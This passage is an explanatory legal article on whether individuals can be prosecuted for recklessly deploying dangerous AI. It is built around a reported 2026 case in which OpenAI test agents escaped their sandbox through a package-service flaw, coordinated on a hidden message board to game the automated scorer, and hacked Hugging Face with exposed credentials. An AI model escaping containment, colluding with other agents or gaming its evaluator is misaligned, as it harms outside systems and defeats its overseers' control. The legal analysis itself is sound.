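# Criminal liability of individuals for recklessly deploying catastrophically dangerous AI

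## The question and the legal ideas it rests on

Criminal liability for deploying dangerous AI concerns the people who decide to release or run an AI system, rather than the system itself or the company that owns it. The questions are whether a court could convict them if the system caused catastrophic harm, meaning death, injury or destruction on a mass scale, whether it could convict them merely for creating the risk, and what a prosecutor would have to prove about their state of mind. Deployment here includes running a system inside the company that built it as well as releasing it to others. Internal use matters because the case lawyers now argue about most did not involve a release. In July 2026, AI models undergoing internal testing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers.

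### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, and a research prototype it never intended to release. Both ran as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. They ran inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. It had mistakenly included some impossible tasks, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

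According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

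OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, an outside group that evaluates frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Nobody disputes the scale, but the figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI tools to read most of the transcripts.

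The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

If a human hacker had done all this, prosecutors could have chosen from several charges. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that, as it is, "no criminal offense squarely fits the conduct". An AI system is not a legal person, so no court can try it. The people at OpenAI can be tried, but no evidence has emerged that any of them wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company describes the agents' actions as unintended.

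One clause of the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, suggests that a prosecutor could use this clause, because running a model built to exploit software, with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world, might amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and somebody must have intended the break-in. The alert also cites the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose conviction an appeals court upheld after his self-replicating program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. That case is of limited help to a prosecutor because Morris released his program so that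 it would spread, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. No court has yet ruled on how the statute applies to frontier AI.

Former US Justice Department officials disagree about how readily the department could prosecute a company over its AI agents. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) quoted one, Michael Zweiback, who thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Another, Kiran Raj, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that runs it. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models intending to commit a crime, which would exclude those who were merely careless.

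### Civil and criminal liability

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general filed a civil suit against two OpenAI entities, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists "Does 1-100" as defendants, placeholders for parties whom the state may identify later. It does not list any executive or engineer by name. California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It can win all of these without proving any individual guilty.

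Civil liability mainly settles matters between parties by requiring someone to pay compensation or stop doing what causes the harm. The injured party usually sues, though public authorities can too, and in an ordinary civil claim they need only show that the allegation is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted person may go to prison.

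Slabe favours criminal prosecution because damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong. A conviction is a public condemnation, and a court can attach orders to it, such as the withdrawal of a model. He also points out that Hugging Face never sued. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was sensible for a smaller firm that depends on larger ones, but it shows that private claims may do little when the victim has reasons not to bring them. California's suit weakens this point somewhat, since it shows that a government can use civil law when the victim does not.

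### Conduct and state of mind

Most crimes have two parts, which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, sets out under their Latin names. The *actus reus* is the conduct, which can be an act or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. The *mens rea* is the guilty state of mind that the offence requires. A driver who kills a pedestrian during a first, unforeseeable seizure has committed no crime, because the driver had no guilty mind. Someone who plans a murder but does nothing about it has also committed no crime, because there was no conduct.

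Criminal law ranks states of mind from most to least blameworthy. The owner of a fierce dog could have any of them.

- Intention: he sets the dog on the postman because he wants the postman hurt.
- Knowledge: he opens the gate to fetch his newspaper, practically certain that the dog will bite the postman standing there. He would rather it did not, but he opens the gate.
- Recklessness: he knows that the dog has lunged at strangers before, and takes it through a crowded hallway without a muzzle because the muzzle is a nuisance. He is knowingly taking a serious risk that he cannot justify.
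- Negligence: he has never noticed that the latch on the gate has rusted through, though any careful owner would have.

The hallway example comes from *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security recounts. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs that had been threatening or out of control about thirty times. She had heard repeated warnings and admitted that she was not strong enough to hold the dogs, but she continued to walk them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder as well as manslaughter, and the appeals depended on how much danger she had to be aware of.

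Gross negligence and strict liability are near the bottom of the ladder. Gross negligence means falling so far below reasonable care that the law punishes it even if the person never noticed the risk. Strict liability requires no fault, so a prosecutor need only prove what happened. Many civil-law countries, including Germany, also recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. It covers some of what an English or American lawyer would call recklessness.

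For AI companies, the most important distinction is between recklessness and negligence. After OpenAI's report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. In criminal law, the difference between missing a sign and failing to act on it may mean years in prison. A manager who missed a sign was negligent at most, while one who saw it, understood it and carried on may have been reckless. Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" when he opened an inquiry in September, as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* discusses hypothetical cases of agents misbehaving. It argues that the humans involved are negligent at worst, for failing to catch errors in an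 agent's behaviour or training, and that negligence is not enough under many US statutes that require a person to act "knowingly" or "willfully".

The required state of mind must also concern a specific risk. Someone who knew that an AI agent might escape its sandbox and cheat on a test did not necessarily know that it might shut down a hospital. To charge a decision-maker over mass deaths, a prosecutor would have to show that the person was aware of a danger to life. Proof of a generally careless attitude to security would not be enough.

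### Offences of harm and offences of danger

Manslaughter is a result offence, which means that nobody has committed it until someone dies. Drink-driving is an endangerment offence, where the crime is creating a danger, so a drunk driver is guilty whether or not they crash.

Most prosecutions over dangerous technology have followed a death. When three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide, on the theory that its executives had known of the design flaw and tolerated it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. Result offences, which require that a specified harm occur, have a drawback when the feared harm is a catastrophe. Prosecution can begin only after the harm is done, and human extinction would make it impossible. Result offences also make guilt depend on luck. If a company ran a dangerous system ten times without incident, the people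 who approved it would have committed no result offence. In most common-law systems, they would not be guilty of an attempt either unless they intended to bring about the crime.

Endangerment offences let prosecutors act before anyone is harmed, without having to trace a particular death to a particular decision. But someone must define in advance what counts as dangerous, which is fairly easy for blood alcohol and much harder for an AI model whose developers discover its abilities by testing. Existing hacking law does little to cover this kind of danger. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, namely whether the law should punish the negligent or reckless release of systems that could do cyber damage in the real world. This would be an endangerment offence because the system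 would only have to be capable of causing harm.

### The company and the people in it

Courts can convict companies as well as people, but they can only fine a company or place it under supervision. In the United States, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit. English law is narrower and generally requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within his or her authority. As Slabe notes, both rules require a human to have had the guilty mind, so when an AI agent acts on its own, the company is as hard to convict as its staff. He proposes a new offence for companies. If a company were convicted, its shareholders would bear the fine and its executives' reputations would suffer, but the conviction would not give those executives a criminal record.

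People are usually guilty only of what they did or deliberately helped someone else do. US law has one notable exception, the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Two Supreme Court decisions that Slabe cites, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. An officer could be convicted without knowing of the violation, but had a defence if he could show that he was powerless to prevent it. The doctrine applies only to certain regulatory offences, and nobody has extended it to homicide.

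Criminal liability does not always reach a company's senior decision-makers. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device, according to Just Security. She was closest to the accident but had no part in deciding how the car worked or whether it was ready for the road.

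### Who decides on a deployment

Many people in an AI company contribute to a deployment. Researchers build the model and choose what to train it for, evaluators measure what it can do, and safety staff judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Executives approve or delay the release, and the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, may keep some of the largest decisions for itself. For the purposes of criminal liability, only people with the authority to approve, delay or stop the deployment are decision-makers. Companies organize these roles differently, but the main decision points are much the same, and most of them came up in the Hugging Face incident.

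| Decision | Who usually takes it | What happened at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to train the model for | Researchers, with executives controlling the budget | Researchers trained the prototype for persistence and for work alongside other agents |
| Whether to run it internally, and with which safeguards | Researchers and evaluators | The hacking tests ran with certain safeguards off |
| Whether to stop after a warning | Security and safety staff, or executives if someone alerts them | On 27 June on-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
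| Whether to resume after a breach | Heads of security or research, sometimes executives | Testing resumed on 7 July, after two days of repairs |
| Whether to release it | Executives, sometimes with the board | The question never arose, as the prototype was for internal use |
| Whether to withdraw it | Executives | On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype |

The two decisions that look worst in hindsight were made on 27 June and 7 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. They shut it down, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew of, and the tests started again. OpenAI does not name who approved the restart in its chronology,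 but it says that the significance of the agents' messages to one another was not apparent at the time to leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

If that is right, the people who had seen the warning signs were not the people who had the power to halt the programme. But this is the company's own account, and the company is now defending a lawsuit over the same events.

### Four views

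Writers who accept that recklessly deploying AI could be catastrophic disagree about how criminal law should treat it. Their positions fall into four groups.

- Existing criminal law is enough, because someone who recklessly deploys a system that kills people is already guilty of manslaughter or a similar offence.
- Legislatures need to create a new national offence, written for AI, because the existing ones leave gaps or apply only after the harm.
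- The crime should be an international one, on the model of ecocide (a proposed crime of causing severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage) or of postericide, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon's term for intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about near human extinction.
- States should not prosecute individuals for such decisions at all, and should rely on regulation, civil damages and the liability of companies.

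The four views differ on four points. They disagree about what counts as reckless when experts differ over how dangerous a system is, and about what a prosecutor could prove against a particular person in a company where knowledge and authority are spread among many people. The international proposal depends on what the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can try. The ICC tries individuals, but only for the crimes defined in its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. All four views also rest on some belief about deterrence, namely whether the prospect of prison would make the people in charge act more carefully or would only make them more guarded about what they put in writing.

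## The view that existing criminal law already reaches reckless deployers

Someone who recklessly causes a death by any means, such as a car, a crane or a contaminated batch of medicine, can be guilty of manslaughter. People who think existing law is enough see no reason to treat an AI model differently, and they believe prosecutors lack only the will to bring a case.

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers. Drunk drivers know they are making a crash far more likely, and courts jail people for taking that risk. Baker argues that the executives understand AI's dangers better than anyone and are taking the risk for money, so they should face prison too if they test their systems without proper safeguards. He looks to state prosecutors to bring the cases. He expects the Trump administration's attorney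 general, Todd Blanche, would prosecute only in the hope of a payoff for dropping the charges.

Baker sets extinction aside as far-fetched and imagines three smaller disasters. In the first, an AI system hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. In the second, AI falsifies clinical trial data, and regulators approve a useless or dangerous drug. In the third, AI scrambles a bank's records so badly that nobody can reconstruct them. He also mentions a real near miss, in which a mistaken AI report led the US Navy to send helicopters to board a Chinese cargo ship. Somebody checked the information and called them back in time.

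Baker's comparison with drunk driving is weaker as a legal argument than as a moral one, because drunk driving is a specific offence with a measurable limit and he does not identify an equivalent for AI. Unless more general offences cover reckless AI deployment, his comparison is an argument for a new law.

The Common Dreams opinion essay *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they had created broke the law. Prosecution in every such case would mean liability without fault, which existing law rarely imposes for serious crimes. Some people who fear human extinction ask why it should be legal to build a machine that might kill everyone if it malfunctioned, when recklessly endangering one person is already a crime.

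The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, goes further and argues that AI companies intended the break-ins their systems carried out. He reasons that the behaviour followed foreseeably from deliberate design choices, and that a person who tries to hack one computer and ends up in another still has the necessary intent. But in English and American law, someone who merely foresees a possible result is reckless at most. Intent can carry over from one target to another only if somebody meant to break into the first without permission, and a company attacking its own test environment has permission. The case for existing law is stronger when it rests on offences that require only recklessness.

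### Homicide

In the United States these are mostly state offences. Federal homicide law applies mainly on federal land and to certain protected victims, so state prosecutors, whom Baker prefers, would have to bring most cases anyway. A state can normally prosecute a homicide if the victim died there, even if someone in California made the decision that caused the death.

State criminal codes differ, but many borrow from the *Model Penal Code*, a template completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It has no force until a legislature adopts it. These are its main offences that could apply to a reckless deployment.

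| Offence | What must happen | State of mind | Longest ordinary sentence under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder by extreme indifference | A death | Recklessness showing extreme indifference to the value of human life | Life |
| Manslaughter | A death | Recklessness | 10 years |
| Negligent homicide | A death | Negligence, if it is a gross departure from reasonable care | 5 years |
| Causing a catastrophe | A catastrophe, by certain means | Purpose or knowledge; or recklessness | 10 years; or 5 if reckless |
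| Risking a catastrophe | A risk of catastrophe, by certain means | Recklessness | 1 year |
| Reckless endangerment | Conduct that puts, or may put, someone in danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | 1 year |

Suppose that evaluators in Baker's traffic example had told the company's chief executive that the model tended to break into outside systems when it got stuck, including ones that control machinery. She approved a test with a live internet connection anyway because waiting would have postponed a product launch. The model took over the traffic lights, and six people died.

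To convict a deployer of manslaughter, a prosecutor would have to prove that her decision to release the model caused the deaths and that she knew it carried a serious, unjustifiable risk of killing someone. The prosecutor would not have to show that she wanted anybody hurt or that the model had committed a crime. If she had never read the evaluators' report on the model, she might still be guilty of negligent homicide, which the American Law Institute treats as a lesser felony. Many states use the older term involuntary manslaughter, which in Pennsylvania covers deaths caused in a "reckless or grossly negligent manner".

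A murder charge would be harder to prove, but prosecutors would not need to show that the chief executive thought deaths were likely. In the dog-mauling case of *People v. Knoller*, the trial judge thought murder required awareness of a high probability of death, while the Court of Appeal thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court took a position between the two, holding that the defendant must know her conduct endangers another person's life. This standard matters for AI because a developer may think a system will very probably kill no one but has a small chance of killing a great many people.

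Just Security reads *Knoller* more cautiously, as requiring egregious facts. In its example, a developer might be convicted for refusing to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards despite repeated, credible warnings that a model is being used for specific and imminent serious harm. The chief executive in the traffic example had one report about a general tendency. That might support a manslaughter charge, but it is far less warning than Marjorie Knoller had from thirty or so incidents.

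English law has a form of manslaughter that does not require the defendant to have noticed the danger. In *R v Adomako* (1994) the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose. For this offence, gross negligence manslaughter, the prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it
- a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death
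- the breach caused the death
- the breach was bad enough to count as a crime.

In England and Wales, gross negligence manslaughter carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Court of Appeal limited the offence in 2017, in a way that may exclude a chief executive who approves a release without asking whether anyone has tested it. It quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had not properly examined the back of a boy's eyes. A proper examination would have revealed the condition that later killed him. The court held that the risk of death had to be foreseeable from what a reasonable optometrist would have known at the time, without the results of the examination she failed to carry out.

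Applied to AI, the Rose ruling would mean that an executive who skipped a safety evaluation could not be convicted on the basis of what the evaluation would have found. A prosecutor would have to show that the danger was obvious without it, perhaps from the behaviour of earlier models. The ruling may therefore give a company that skips testing more legal protection than one that tests its models and ignores the results.

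### Endangerment and catastrophe

A prosecutor who wants to act before anyone dies could charge reckless endangerment. In the traffic example, the chief executive could be guilty of it even if someone had disconnected the model before it reached the lights. Ordinary cases involve people who fire guns into the air or drive through crowded streets to escape the police. Those who support using the offence against AI companies prefer to compare them to a builder who uses substandard steel in a bridge, because they see the companies' work as shoddy engineering on a safety-critical system.

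Under the Model Penal Code, reckless endangerment is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, which is very little for putting a city at risk. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has no general offence of reckless endangerment, only laws against particular dangers, such as reckless driving. If a reckless deployment there hurt nobody, state prosecutors might have no suitable charge.

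In England, the offence of public nuisance might fit better. Under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, a person commits it by intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors have used the offence mainly against disruptive protesters, but its wording does not limit it to them.

Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code, on catastrophes, contains the American offence closest in spirit to the fear about AI. Its drafters took the idea from European laws against creating a "common danger". They were thinking of forces known to be capable of widespread devastation, such as fire and flood, and they noted that technology was adding new ones, such as radioactive material.

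Pennsylvania adopted the section almost word for word. Justia's *Causing or risking catastrophe* (2017) lists the means the statute covers: explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, the collapse of a building, the release of poison gas, radioactive material "or other harmful or destructive force or substance", and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly causing a catastrophe is a second-degree felony. Pennsylvania punishes merely risking one more harshly than the Code does, as a third-degree felony with up to seven years in prison. But according to FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, the risk must arise from the use of "fire, explosives or other dangerous means listed in subsection (a)".

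Whether this wording covers software depends on the phrase "any other means". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. A judge who took that approach could find an AI model too different from listed items such as an avalanche to be covered. A good reply is that the list already contains a general phrase for forces and substances, so "any other means" would add nothing if it covered only more of them. The offence of risking a catastrophe raises a further difficulty because it refers to "listed" means, and a means described only as "any other" is arguably not listed. But the Pennsylvania Supreme Court has quoted the catch-all phrase as part of the list.

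The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision about a nightclub is more helpful to prosecutors than its cases about fires or chemicals. In 2000 part of Pier 34 in Philadelphia collapsed into the Delaware River while people were in a club on it, and three of them died. According to a press account on the website of the law firm Kline & Specter (2025), a pier expert testified that hours before the collapse he had warned the two men who ran the site that the end of the pier would go down "like dominoes". The trial judge threw out the charge of risking a catastrophe, ruling that the men had not used fire, explosives or any other dangerous means. Justice Castille (2005), writing for the Supreme Court, reinstated the charge and held that continuing to advertise the pier and open it to the public was itself the use of dangerous means.

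By that reasoning, the dangerous means can be an ordinary commercial decision to keep something open after a warning, and a decision to keep a model running is fairly similar. But the pier was a physical structure that could fall on people, and no Pennsylvania court has had to decide whether software qualifies. Prosecutors would have a reasonable argument if a model controlled traffic lights or a chemical plant, and a weaker one if the alleged catastrophe was the loss of a bank's records.

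Other states' wording could lead to different results. The *Maine Revised Statutes* list viruses, toxins and other means, then add only a "force or substance that is dangerous to human life and difficult to confine". The second half of that phrase describes an escaped AI agent fairly well, but software is hardly a substance, and a court would have to stretch to call it a force. This obstacle doesn't arise in New Jersey, because the New Jersey Courts' standard jury instruction, *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), contains no list of means. It requires only that the defendant recklessly created a risk of widespread injury or damage, "even if no such injury or damage occurs".

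New Jersey defines the harm narrowly. Under New Jersey Courts' *Knowingly or Recklessly Failing to Take Reasonable Measures*, widespread injury or damage means serious injury to at least five people, or damage to at least five homes or to a building that would normally hold 25 people. Baker's traffic disaster could meet that definition, but the ruined bank records could not. Nor could the Hugging Face break-in, unless someone showed that it had put people or buildings at risk.

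Pennsylvania and New Jersey also punish people who fail to prevent a catastrophe. Pennsylvania's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Failure to prevent catastrophe*, applies to anyone who knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable measures, if they had a legal duty to act or "did or assented to the act causing or threatening the catastrophe". The word "assented" fits managers who approve a system that engineers run. A head of research who signed off on a test, learned that the model had escaped and let the test continue would meet this description, if the danger was great enough to count as a catastrophe. The offence is only a misdemeanour.

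### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

All the offences above require proof that the defendant was at least negligent. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, designed for people at the top of companies, lets prosecutors proceed without that proof.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a small firm in Buffalo, New York, that bought medicines from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. After the firm shipped some adulterated or mislabelled medicines, the government charged both the firm and Dotterweich under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the firm but convicted him. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. The majority reasoned that customers could not protect themselves from bad medicine, and that Congress had chosen to put the burden on people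 in a position to check it.

John Park had far less direct control over the events that led to his conviction. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park had heard about the problem and asked a subordinate, who told him that the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was dealing with it. When inspectors returned, they still found signs of rodents. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, holding that executives in his position have a duty to look for violations and correct them, and to put measures in place to prevent them.

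An officer who pleads powerlessness as a defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Delegating the problem did not make Park powerless. A chief executive who could have cancelled an AI test would have trouble using the defence, though she might argue that no known safeguard would have contained the model once the test had begun.

Park was fined $250 in total. Courts accept convictions without proof of fault partly because the penalties are small, and the Supreme Court has treated a long possible sentence as a reason to require a guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), where the owner of an unregistered machine gun faced up to ten years in prison, the Court required proof that he knew what kind of gun he had. The doctrine applied to Park still allows prison sentences. Two egg producers, Austin DeCoster and his son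 Peter, each received three months after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of people ill, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. But such short sentences for so much harm show that the doctrine is far from homicide law.

The doctrine also requires a regulatory offence. In Baker's clinical-trial example, officers of the company that sold the drug might be liable under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but executives of the company that built the AI would not be unless they had a responsible role in the sale. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its penalties are civil. If a legislature made it a crime to break such rules, prosecutors could try to apply *Park* to AI executives. Until then, the doctrine mostly shows that American courts are willing to punish senior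 people for dangers they should have controlled.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is the first state to test part of this argument on a leading AI company. On 21 April 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. State prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on which ammunition went with which gun, and when and where on campus he would find more people.

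The legal theory rests on aiding and abetting rather than recklessness. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that anyone in Florida who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. Uthmeier argues that a human who had given the same advice would face a murder charge. He accepts that ChatGPT is not a person, and in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* he called the possible criminality of a language model "uncharted territory".

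The comparison with a human adviser leaves out intent, which is the hardest element to prove. An accomplice must intend the crime to happen, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of Ikner's plans, let alone shared them. Just Security uses two federal prosecutions to illustrate how much courts expect. Managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, went to prison or faced conviction after the government showed that staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. A general-purpose chatbot looks much more like the other defendant, FedEx, which kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings but gave them the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

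Florida prosecutors might do better with a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence. They would then need to identify someone at OpenAI who knew that ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and left it unchanged. They would also have to persuade a jury that this person caused the deaths, even though a gunman chose to kill.

Prosecutors appear interested in what OpenAI knew and who was in charge. Their subpoenas demanded the company's policies and training materials, covering just over two years, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also asked for lists of OpenAI's executives, directors and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Uthmeier has spoken of the company's culpability but has not named any individual as a suspect. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told Newsday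 that the company had shared information with law enforcement on its own initiative.

Prosecutors had announced no charges by the end of September, five months after the investigation began. Uthmeier had brought a separate civil case on 1 June, as Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. On 28 September he asked the court in that case for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, a move that Perry (2026) described in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* as a step up in his legal challenge. Uthmeier is also seeking a new state law with heavy fines for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

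### Objections and replies

Slabe objects that existing law forces prosecutors to fit an AI's conduct to the elements of a crime, which is awkward when the AI has no mind. This is a serious problem for Florida's accomplice theory and for most hacking charges. It matters much less for manslaughter or risking a catastrophe, where the conduct on trial is the human decision to run the system, just as a builder is tried for his own conduct when a bridge collapses. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* similarly argues that computer-misuse laws in Britain and the United States still apply when software performs the act, and that the difficult questions are about the organisation behind it.

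A harder objection to answer is that courts dislike punishing people for creating speculative risks. Most conduct that the law treats as reckless has already killed people in much the same way, so nobody needs to argue about whether the danger is real. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping its developers' control, so a defence lawyer could say that the prosecution was asking the jury to convict on the basis of a prediction.

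In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (Larsen, 1985), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a service station owner and his two sons for risking a catastrophe. The men had charged up to $200 a truckload to let industrial waste go down a borehole into an abandoned mine. In July 1979 the waste burst out into the Susquehanna River and spread some 60 miles downstream, reaching the intake of a town's water supply. A fast and expensive clean-up contained most of it. The court held that it was "of no moment" that the authorities had averted an actual disaster, and that prosecutors did not need an expert to testify about exactly how toxic the waste was.

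That ruling helps supporters of existing law because it means that a near miss can be a crime and that the state does not have to prove precisely how bad the outcome would have been. But the court divided four to three. The dissenters thought the prosecution had to show that the dumping really could have caused widespread injury, and they pointed out that the record contained no evidence of even one dead fish. Their example was a lighted match dropped on the marble floor of a skyscraper, which is careless but risks a catastrophe only if something nearby can burn. Experts disagree about whether the conditions for a catastrophe exist when an AI model is deployed. *Scatena* also involved an enormous spill that everyone could see, so even the majority was not punishing a purely theoretical danger.

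The risk may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. In the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Hughes* (1976), a factory worker spilled solvent, lit a cigarette and threw the match on the floor, starting a fire that killed two people. The court upheld his conviction partly because the company had repeatedly warned its workers against using matches there. After July 2026, anyone who runs a hacking test with the safeguards off knows that agents have escaped from such a test. Just Security considers developers' current risk of prosecution low, but expects it to rise as the dangers become better understood.

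Another objection is that courts read criminal statutes narrowly, so that people can know in advance what is forbidden. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from inspectors. The statute made it a crime to destroy a "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A fish is a tangible object, but the controlling opinion limited the phrase to things used to record or preserve information. Courts could easily take a similar approach to a list that begins with explosions and floods, and decide that it doesn't cover software.

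Not all courts read criminal statutes narrowly, however. Under the Model Penal Code, courts are to interpret its offences according to the "fair import" of their terms, and Pennsylvania's highest court followed that approach in *Hughes*. The pier case shows how far the approach can go, although the ruling only allowed the catastrophe charge to go to trial. At the trial, the defence argued that the two men would never have opened the pier if they had known it was dangerous, since the son of one of them was working there that night. They entered pleas in May 2007, seven years after the collapse, and avoided a second trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pier 34 owner, operator enter pleas, avoid retrial in collapse* (2007).

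Prosecutors must also be willing to use these laws. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about developers whose tools other people misuse, not people who run a dangerous system themselves, but the remark does not suggest much enthusiasm for testing old offences on AI companies. That gives Baker another reason to look to the states, where he expects plenty of room for prosecutions. But a prosecutor can also use broad offences to get publicity or a settlement, and a state attorney general could commit the same abuse that Baker fears from Blanche.

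## The view that a new national offence is needed

People who want a new offence think legislatures should write a crime for AI that individuals can commit and that does not require anyone to have died, rather than leave courts to decide whether existing offences apply. To charge an AI executive with risking a catastrophe in Pennsylvania, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that the offence covers software as well as listed dangers such as avalanches and poison gas. California has no general endangerment offence that prosecutors could use.

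The main argument for a new offence is that prosecutors could act earlier. If the crime is running a dangerous system without the required safeguards, they can bring charges after a near miss. Lawmakers can also set a penalty that fits the danger, in place of the Model Penal Code's one-year maximum for reckless endangerment.

A new offence can also specify the developer's duty in advance. In a manslaughter trial, the jury decides afterwards what a careful developer would have done. A statute could instead require developers to test a model for certain abilities before running it, and to find the cause of a breach before restarting. Failing to test would then be a crime whatever the test would have found, which would remove the advantage that the Honey Rose ruling may give to executives who never ask for a test.

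Supporters add that a new law would be fairer to defendants, since AI executives would expect a law about AI to apply to them. But how much warning the law gives depends on how it describes the duty. A detailed list of required tests may be out of date within months. If the law instead requires "appropriate measures", a court decides afterwards what was appropriate, much as it judges a defendant's conduct in a manslaughter case.

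### Italy's Article 437-bis

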